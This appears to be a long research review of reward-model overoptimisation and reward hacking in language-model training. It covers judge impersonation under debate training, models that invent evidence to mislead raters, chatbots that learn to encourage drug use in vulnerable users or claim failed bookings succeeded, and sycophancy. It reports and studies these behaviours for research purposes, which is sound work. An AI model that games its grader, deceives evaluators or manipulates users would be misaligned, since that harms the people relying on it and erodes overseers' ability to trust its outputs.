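In their 2020 work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues tested a reward model's predictions against human judgements. They trained several policies against an early version of the reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies drifted much further than others from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement. For the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

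ROUGE, a cruder predictor than the reward model, automatically scores how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. When the team used ROUGE to pick the best of many summaries, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only learned to imitate. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model agreed 62% of the time.

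Each point on such a curve takes many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

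### What the fitted curves say

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from theory. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the predictor's errors lower it as the policy drifts. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for values up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

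If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gain reaches its maximum of 1 at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers, 0.66 with 60,000, and zero with about 24 million. Halving β would double both the maximum gain and the value of d at which it occurs.

In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then declines more gently than in best-of-n. At twice the d where each method peaks, reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its maximum gain, whatever the values of α and β, while best-of-n has lost all of its gain. But this doesn't make reinforcement learning safer in practice, because it also drifts much faster. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. When the team plotted the gold score against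 the predicted score instead of against drift, the two methods looked much more alike.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, and β fell smoothly. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the largest gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and the d at which it occurs from 2.7 to 4.5. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result, while going through the same ones four times instead of once made no difference.

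A brief test compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked after almost the same drift, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to settle whether more capable policies find the predictor's errors sooner, and both models are tiny by current standards.

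The gold score came from a model, not from people. That model and the small reward models were all built from GPT-3, so they may have shared mistakes that never appeared as a gap between their scores. The set-up also leaves out verdict error, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Stiennon and colleagues' earlier result shows the same rise and fall with real people's verdicts, though in much less detail.

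### Which errors do harm

A predictor can be badly wrong and do no damage if its errors don't change how answers to the same prompt compare with each other. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a predictor that adds the same amount to every score. If it rates every answer three points too high, the best answer still has the highest score, so best-of-n picks the same answer as it would without the error. The offset can vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for all answers to a given prompt.

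Random errors of this kind waste effort without reversing progress. Suppose the predicted score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that raising the predicted score by one point then raises quality, on average, by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, each extra predicted point brings 0.75 points of real improvement. Real quality rises more slowly than the predicted score, but it always rises with more optimisation, so a curve that turns downwards must have another cause.

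Gao and colleagues think that optimising hard against a reward model fails mainly because the policy leaves the range of answers the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop being useful. OpenAI's researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

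Correcting for one known error may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that, for DPO-family methods, a length penalty changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Drift is also an imperfect warning sign. Wahi points out that a policy can change a lot in ways its evaluator judges accurately, while a small change can make it repeat a trick it could already perform. He cites a production system in which a revised prompt adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, without any retraining of the model. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

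### Simulated annotators who disagree

Researchers can study overoptimisation cheaply if models can stand in for human annotators, but the models have to fail in the same way as the annotators. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator in which models compare pairs of answers as crowdworkers would, at a fiftieth of the cost. Its first version, a single GPT-4 prompt, agreed with human annotators 65% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 66% of the time, so by the usual measure the prompt was about as good as a person.

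The single-prompt simulator still gave misleading results about training, especially about overoptimisation. Its verdicts were far more consistent than a crowd's. Dubois and colleagues replaced it with 13 simulated annotators that used different models, prompts and examples, and randomly reversed 25% of the verdicts. With this noisier crowd, overoptimisation appeared much as it did with human feedback. The new simulator also ranked 11 training methods and existing models in nearly the same order as a parallel process that used people for both training and evaluation (a rank correlation of 0.98).

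Overoptimisation can happen without noisy labels. Gao and colleagues' gold model gave consistent labels, and the scores it gave still fell after enough optimisation. But inconsistent labels make a reward model less accurate for the same number of comparisons, which should make the fall start earlier. A developer who tests a training method with consistent AI labels may therefore overestimate how much optimisation it would tolerate with people's labels.

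### Rubrics that change at every step

The same curves appear when AI judges mark answers against written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Each question had its own rubric, averaging about 30 criteria, and the training judge, GPT-4o mini, marked which of them an answer met. Every 20 steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 new medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked these answers. Sonnet cost 20 times as much to run and served as the gold judge.

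Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240 the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score for the same test answers kept climbing, to 72%. By step 600 the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 points to as much as 44. On the training questions the policy was earning about 98% of the available reward, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have seen nothing wrong. A second run, on science questions, went worse, with the gold score falling from 67.5% to about 46%.

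A judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount could not have produced this pattern, because that would shift its whole curve up or down without changing the shape. A gold judge that became harsher as the policy's style changed could have produced it, so Yang and colleagues looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. Measured against the gold judge's marks on the medical test, the training judge wrongly passed 41.5% of criteria at step 600 and wrongly failed 2.5%. This supports the explanation that the policy had learned to exploit the training judge, although no person marked the answers.

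Yang and colleagues blame the fixed rubric. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and recur across questions. Once the policy learns an easy way to satisfy such a criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, training rewards the habit at every step. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria each time it calculates a reward. It scores all the answers to a question at that step on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Tests still use the full rubric.

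Dropping criteria at random changes how steady the reward is, but not which answers do better on average. Suppose one answer beats its rivals on a single criterion worth 4 points, and another beats them on four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of counting, both answers have an average advantage of 2 points. But the first answer's advantage is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Training makes slower progress in directions where the signal is noisy, so random dropping should discourage tricks aimed at one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

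| Criteria dropped | Medical test, gold score | Science test, gold score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

These figures are averages over steps 400 to 600. Peak scores on the medical test hardly differed, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. The science run with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. POW3R, a method that gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

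Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If a requirement appears three times, dropping each criterion separately with 50% probability removes all three copies only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which removes the requirement half the time. It raised the gold score by a further 0.8 points on the medical test and 1.5 on the science test.

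Almost every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 50% medical setting, which Yang and colleagues ran twice with a 4-billion-parameter model. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so a difference of two points on the medical test could be chance. The seven-point improvement on science questions is more convincing.

### Giving the judge a critic

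A developer can also help the judge instead of changing what it rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve the problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The team knew the true answers, so it tracked progress against those rather than against another model's opinion.

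The judge alone solved 66.7% of the test problems. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it, which shows that a weaker judge can train a stronger solver for a while. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, to write in an authoritative tone and to declare problems flawed. It impersonated the judge about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60% of the way through. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

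In the debate version, the same policy also learned to act as a critic. After the solver wrote a solution, the critic argued that it was wrong, and the judge read both before voting. If the solver received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25. The judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the policy stopped impersonating the judge.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
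|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues thought it mattered more that accuracy held steady after its peak instead of falling. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that fails slowly is more useful than one that is just as good only briefly. Debate was slower, however, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

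The critic could also hack the judge. In early trials with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and deducted reward for any excess, which kept the contest balanced. At 150 words, the critic was already becoming more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

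With a limit of 100 words, a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly enough for a weak judge to follow. Kenton and colleagues would like a less restrictive method, but they think that critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them. Because of the reward, the critic also learned to attack correct solutions even when its prompt asked it to confirm them, sometimes by quibbling over the wording of the problem.

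The team then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to exploit, and the critic began to invent quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge achieved with one critique. Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster, and asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than using none.

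The result may depend on the task and the models. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. They suggest the results differed because Wells and colleagues' model had already nearly mastered its easier problems. A judge may also find it harder to tell sound objections from merely plausible ones when no answer is provably right.

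### Forecasting the gain before training

All these experiments find the peak by going past it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to estimate beforehand how much a given amount of optimisation will improve human ratings. Their method, PACE, needs a few hundred items that at least two people have rated, along with the predictor's score for each. For a small amount of drift, it forecasts

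gain in human rating = A√KL + B × KL

This equals d(A + Bd), where d is again √KL, and has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n. But this formula is derived from a mathematical approximation, and both coefficients are calculated from the ratings before any optimisation. A is √2 times the correlation between predicted and human scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human scores. B depends on whether items with extreme predicted scores are better or worse than that correlation suggests, with an adjustment for lopsided scores. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off.

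If the correlation is 0.5 and human scores have a standard deviation of 1, A is 0.71. At a KL of 0.10, the first term gives a forecast gain of 0.22. If B is −0.2, the second term reduces this to 0.20. Two predictors with the same correlation can therefore have different forecast gains.

Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts on existing collections of rated summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then gave more weight to high-scoring items in the rest, without training any model. At a KL of 0.10, the average error was between 4% and 17% of the average gain. With GPT-4o as the predictor for summaries, human scores rose by 0.068 and the forecast was off by 0.012. A forecast based only on how consistently people rated the items was off by 0.151, more than twice the gain, because it didn't account for how well the predictor's scores tracked people's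 verdicts.

PACE covers only very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it up to a KL of 0.10, but picking the better of two answers usually gives a KL of about 0.19. In their one test with a trained model, they used DPO with preferences from one reward model and measured the gain with another. The gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal optimisation would have achieved at the same KL. The forecast was off by 0.017, only slightly better than a forecast of no gain, which would have been off by 0.021. PACE may help a developer decide whether a predictor is worth using, but it can't locate the point where strong optimisation starts to do harm.

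### Refreshing the predictor

A developer can also stop periodically, collect human verdicts on the policy's latest answers and fit a new predictor. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If k predictors each cover an equal part of the total distance d, the gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the predictor therefore adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single predictor falls to zero at d = 7.4. Two predictors, each covering half that distance, would leave a gain of about 2.6, nearly twice the maximum from a single predictor.

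This is a calculation rather than a measurement, and it assumes that each new predictor has the same α and β as the last and that the distances can be added together. It also implies that doubling the number of predictors always doubles the largest possible gain, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short. The Atari agents that failed against a fixed predictor are more direct evidence that new labels are needed throughout training, though a program supplied those labels.

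New labels help most with errors that appear only when the policy's answers move outside the range the predictor was trained on. Training the predictor on labels for the policy's current answers soon stops it from rewarding tricks that people recognise. New labels don't reduce the steady loss from random noise, which α represents in the formula, or correct verdict error, which the new predictor will reproduce. As soon as policy training resumes, it also begins selecting for answers that exploit the new predictor's mistakes.

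Each new predictor needs more human labels. If every predictor started from scratch and needed at least the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found necessary, ten of them would take at least 20,000 human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than repeated updates to a reward model to keep working as models improve, because debate uses the policy itself to help the judge.

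### Awareness of the grader

Recent models sometimes recognise that a grader is scoring them, though a policy can exploit its predictor without understanding it. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's system card (its published test report) for Claude Mythos 5, reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high. About 6% were actively exploitative. Gao and colleagues excluded deliberate manipulation from their curves because their models were too weak for it, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it. A held-out measure also becomes less reliable if the policy can recognise when that measure is being used.

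## Experiments in which models learn to win people's approval

A policy can earn high predicted verdicts with output that most readers would reject, such as the repeated headings and placeholder lists that the rubric-trained medical model learned to write. Verdict error is harder to detect because the model misleads the same people who would have to notice it. To measure it, researchers need tasks with known answers that are hidden from the raters.

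### Convincing raters of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test. Groups of three to five people had settled the correct answers with no time limit. In the second, a model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

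The team trained two small open models with reinforcement learning. For each task, they then asked people to judge 250 answers from before training and 250 from after. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements.

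| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

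Actual correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

The raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540).

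Even before training, the reading model invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant, and the model's arguments were often inconsistent. It might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the evidence it invented supported its case and its arguments were consistent. Training also made the programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout let raters find the mistake easily.

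Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

A probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, also failed to detect the problem. It did little better than chance on the misleading programs in this experiment, although a similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

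The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. Raters were wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions even before the models were trained, so three minutes was probably too short for the task. Wen and colleagues did not test how much it would help to give raters more time or to use more expert raters.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Paid raters usually know nothing of the user's life, and the policy knows nothing about them. A company that trains on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down is in a different position, because the policy can adapt to the person giving the verdict. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, in four settings:

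| Setting | Simulated situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by a harmful habit and likes encouragement | To encourage the habit, including drug use and theft |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about doing something risky, and enjoys it if they do it | To leave out the risks and urge the user on |
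| Politics | The user's question hints at their opinions | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The simulated users scored each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the top sixteenth of conversations became positive examples and the bottom sixteenth negative ones. The policy learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, although it had started with safety training and had mostly behaved well.

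In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. The policy could read a note about each user's history and character, and it learned to behave badly with the 2% and normally with everyone else. For example, a restaurant owner called Mateo says he has shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and doesn't know how to stop. When the note described him as receptive to feedback, the policy helped him look for the causes of his anger. When the note described him as easily influenced by the chatbot, the policy told him to shout more.

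The policy could also use clues unrelated to gullibility. In another test, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned to tell them apart even faster. It could also use differences in the users' first messages or, when those were identical, in their later replies. It made more mistakes in the two hardest versions, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

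In these further tests, half of all users were vulnerable, which is a much easier case than 2%. Suppose harmful encouragement scores 9 with a vulnerable user and 2 with anyone else, while sound advice scores 4 and 8. Encouragement then has the higher expected score only if the chance that the user is vulnerable is above 6/11, or about 55%. A weak clue is enough when half of users are vulnerable, but when only 2% are, the clue has to be about 59 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A note that a user believes everything the chatbot tells him might be that informative, but a slightly anxious first message would not be. The 2% result therefore matters most for assistants that remember a lot about their users.

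### Countermeasures that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to every round of training. Even when it made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the policy's scores on standard safety tests, which made the policy look safer than it was.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and another variant used the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned bad behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

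In the booking setting, filtering made the policy subtler. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging people from booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The policy agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. An AI judge can correct users' verdicts when the harm is obvious, but here it had much the same difficulty recognizing the harm as the users did.

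Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

### Gaming a person or gaming a predictor

Neither study trained a policy on people's verdicts about that policy's own answers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on evaluations of similar arguments that people made without a time limit, and the other on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, the reward was a rule that gave a point if the program passed the two simplest official tests. The team chose this rule because raters in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of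 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person and another and 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

However, real people judged the results, and the tricks that raised the predicted verdict also raised the verdict people gave. The experiment therefore shows that models trained against a predictor can become better at misleading people.

Williams and colleagues used no human verdicts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users who gave feedback, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the prompts, so the policy gamed a predictor that was imitating a gullible person. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist and the policy can recognise them, but not how many real people would reward the same behaviour. They acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a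 booking tool that always fails, and say that repeating the experiment with real users would be costly and ethically difficult.

Researchers need three verdicts on the same answers to separate the two kinds of gaming. Suppose a policy gives 100 wrong answers. The predictor approves 90 of them, hurried raters approve 60 of those 90, and careful checkers approve none. Then 60 answers exploit a weakness that the hurried raters share with the predictor, and the other 30 exploit only the predictor. New verdicts from the same raters would correct only those 30.

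Even these counts would not show where a shared weakness came from. The reward model may have learned it from people's mistaken verdicts or may have had a similar one of its own. In the programming task, the researchers introduced the weakness themselves by copying the raters' habits. A direct test would train one policy on people's verdicts and another on predictions of them, then show both policies' wrong answers to new raters. This would take a lot of human time. Wen and colleagues trained on 8,525 reading questions, and judging one answer to each for three minutes would take about 426 hours.

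### Flattery in human preference data

A model can win approval by agreeing with users or praising them. Researchers call this *sycophancy* when it is unwarranted. Sycophancy became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already looked for its origins in human verdicts. For 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons, they had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict people's choices.

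Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

The team then tested crowdworkers and the preference model used to train Claude 2, which predicts human preferences, on similar choices. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies that agreed persuasively, corrected the user, or corrected the user and explained why. The preference model usually favoured the explained correction over agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it favoured agreement 45% of the time. It favoured agreement over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

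The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. They simply found it hard to tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth without looking anything up. The flattering replies were also unusually persuasive because the team had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

When Sharma, Tong and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same preference model selected more truthful replies. Optimising against the model without this request reduced some kinds of sycophancy under best-of-n selection, while other kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so that stage can't be its only source.

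More recent work suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than many had assumed. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in three sets of human comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena's and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

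There were exceptions. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. So the amount of flattery in human verdicts seems to depend on who is judging and what they think their task is. An AI grader made these measurements, though it matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of test cases.

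AI judges can also introduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the team trained one small Llama model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that emphasised its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% in models trained on the values and 36.9% in those trained on the opposites. The team had picked these values because they were likely to increase unwarranted agreement. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

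### Whether people still prefer agreeable assistants

Comparisons between two written answers may miss how people react when an assistant discusses their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. Participants imagined themselves in a written dispute in the first experiment and discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot in the second. In both, people rated flattering advice 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the AI again. They also became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The non-flattering chatbot in the second experiment had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, so people's ratings partly reflect a dislike of being blamed.

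*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful* offers a fairer comparison because it included a neutral assistant.

In a 2026 study, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which they would like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to mention feeling understood, and were no more likely than the others to mention useful advice.

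Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one version each. An "objective" version, told to put accuracy before agreement, scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, and the ordinary version, with no special instructions, scored 4.41. In a separate test where a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary version 59.6%. Training on satisfaction ratings alone would therefore favour the less reliable version.

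Two versions instructed to be more agreeable got ratings similar to the ordinary model's, perhaps because that model already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone. If the problem was tone, a developer could improve the ratings without giving up accuracy.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

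People can also misjudge advice because they haven't yet seen its consequences. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a model predicts the consequences of an answer, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a verdict. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution but see only the prices, and so depend on the assistant for other details.

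Llama-3.1-70B played the customers during training. It talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy, and compared the service at two shops. In the ordinary condition, it judged the service right after deciding. In the hindsight condition, it first learned how the purchase had turned out, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant. They scored the real benefit as 1 for a suitable product, 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable one, with a lower positive score if a customer who cared about price overpaid.

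When the assistant was trained on immediate verdicts, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell below zero. The assistant had learned to say products had features they lacked. When it was trained on verdicts given with hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

The researchers then tested the finished assistants with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked questions, made a decision and rated the service. Those who bought a product learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone then rated the service again.

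| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people's immediate ratings did not show that one assistant was much worse. Their second ratings, which are closer to a considered verdict, differed by more than a point. Predictions of people's later opinions were therefore a better training target here than predictions of their immediate ones. The trial did not compare hindsight with training on real people's ratings, since a model supplied the feedback in both conditions. It was also small, with ten scenarios, and it used prewritten replies and requirements that the participants had not chosen.

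These results differ from those in MONA, where a forecast made without seeing the result was the safer training signal, because the policy could influence different things. In the loan test, it could improve the result by passing hidden information to its later self. In the shop, it could improve the customer's forecast by lying, but it couldn't change the television.

### When the simulated consequences are wrong

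Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can remove the incentive to deceive even if it is inaccurate. If the simulator predicts the consequences without using the assistant's claims, its mistakes don't depend on those claims, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence those mistakes.

This argument covers manipulation, but the policy can still exploit an error the simulator already has. Suppose a simulator predicts that 90% of refurbished televisions will last a year, when only 60% do, and correctly predicts 80% for new ones. If customers care only about reliability, a policy trained on the simulated outcomes will recommend refurbished televisions. It has found a choice that the simulator overrates, without deceiving the simulator. The protection also weakens if the simulator reads the conversation and treats the assistant's claims as true, or if both models have learned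 the same error.

A simulation can also stop too soon. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, a transplant patient skips a day's medication and then tells the chatbot how good it felt. Feedback based on a simulation of only one day would reward the bad advice, so the simulation would have to run until the likely harm appeared. A shop can check its simulated outcomes against the goods customers return, but the real outcomes of medical or career advice may take years to arrive. A developer would therefore have to rely on the simulator for much longer before finding out whether it was right.

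## Company reports of training on users' reactions

A company with a live product can see how real customers react to its models every day, so it does not have to simulate them. Customers press thumbs-up buttons, add heart emojis, keep or delete code, and return the next day or stay away. These reactions are rough expressed verdicts, and they cost almost nothing to collect. Three companies have described how they trained on them and what went wrong.

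| Product | Users' reaction | How the company used it | Reported result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs up or down | One more reward signal among several | Test users liked the new version | Flattery, and a withdrawal that began within three days |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Heart emoji ("Love") | Reward from a model that predicts hearts | 9.7% or 28% more hearts | Needless goodbyes, less helpful answers |
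| Cursor's Composer, 2026 | Edits kept, dissatisfied replies | Reward for retraining as often as every five hours | 2.28% more edits kept | Broken commands, questions in place of edits |

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

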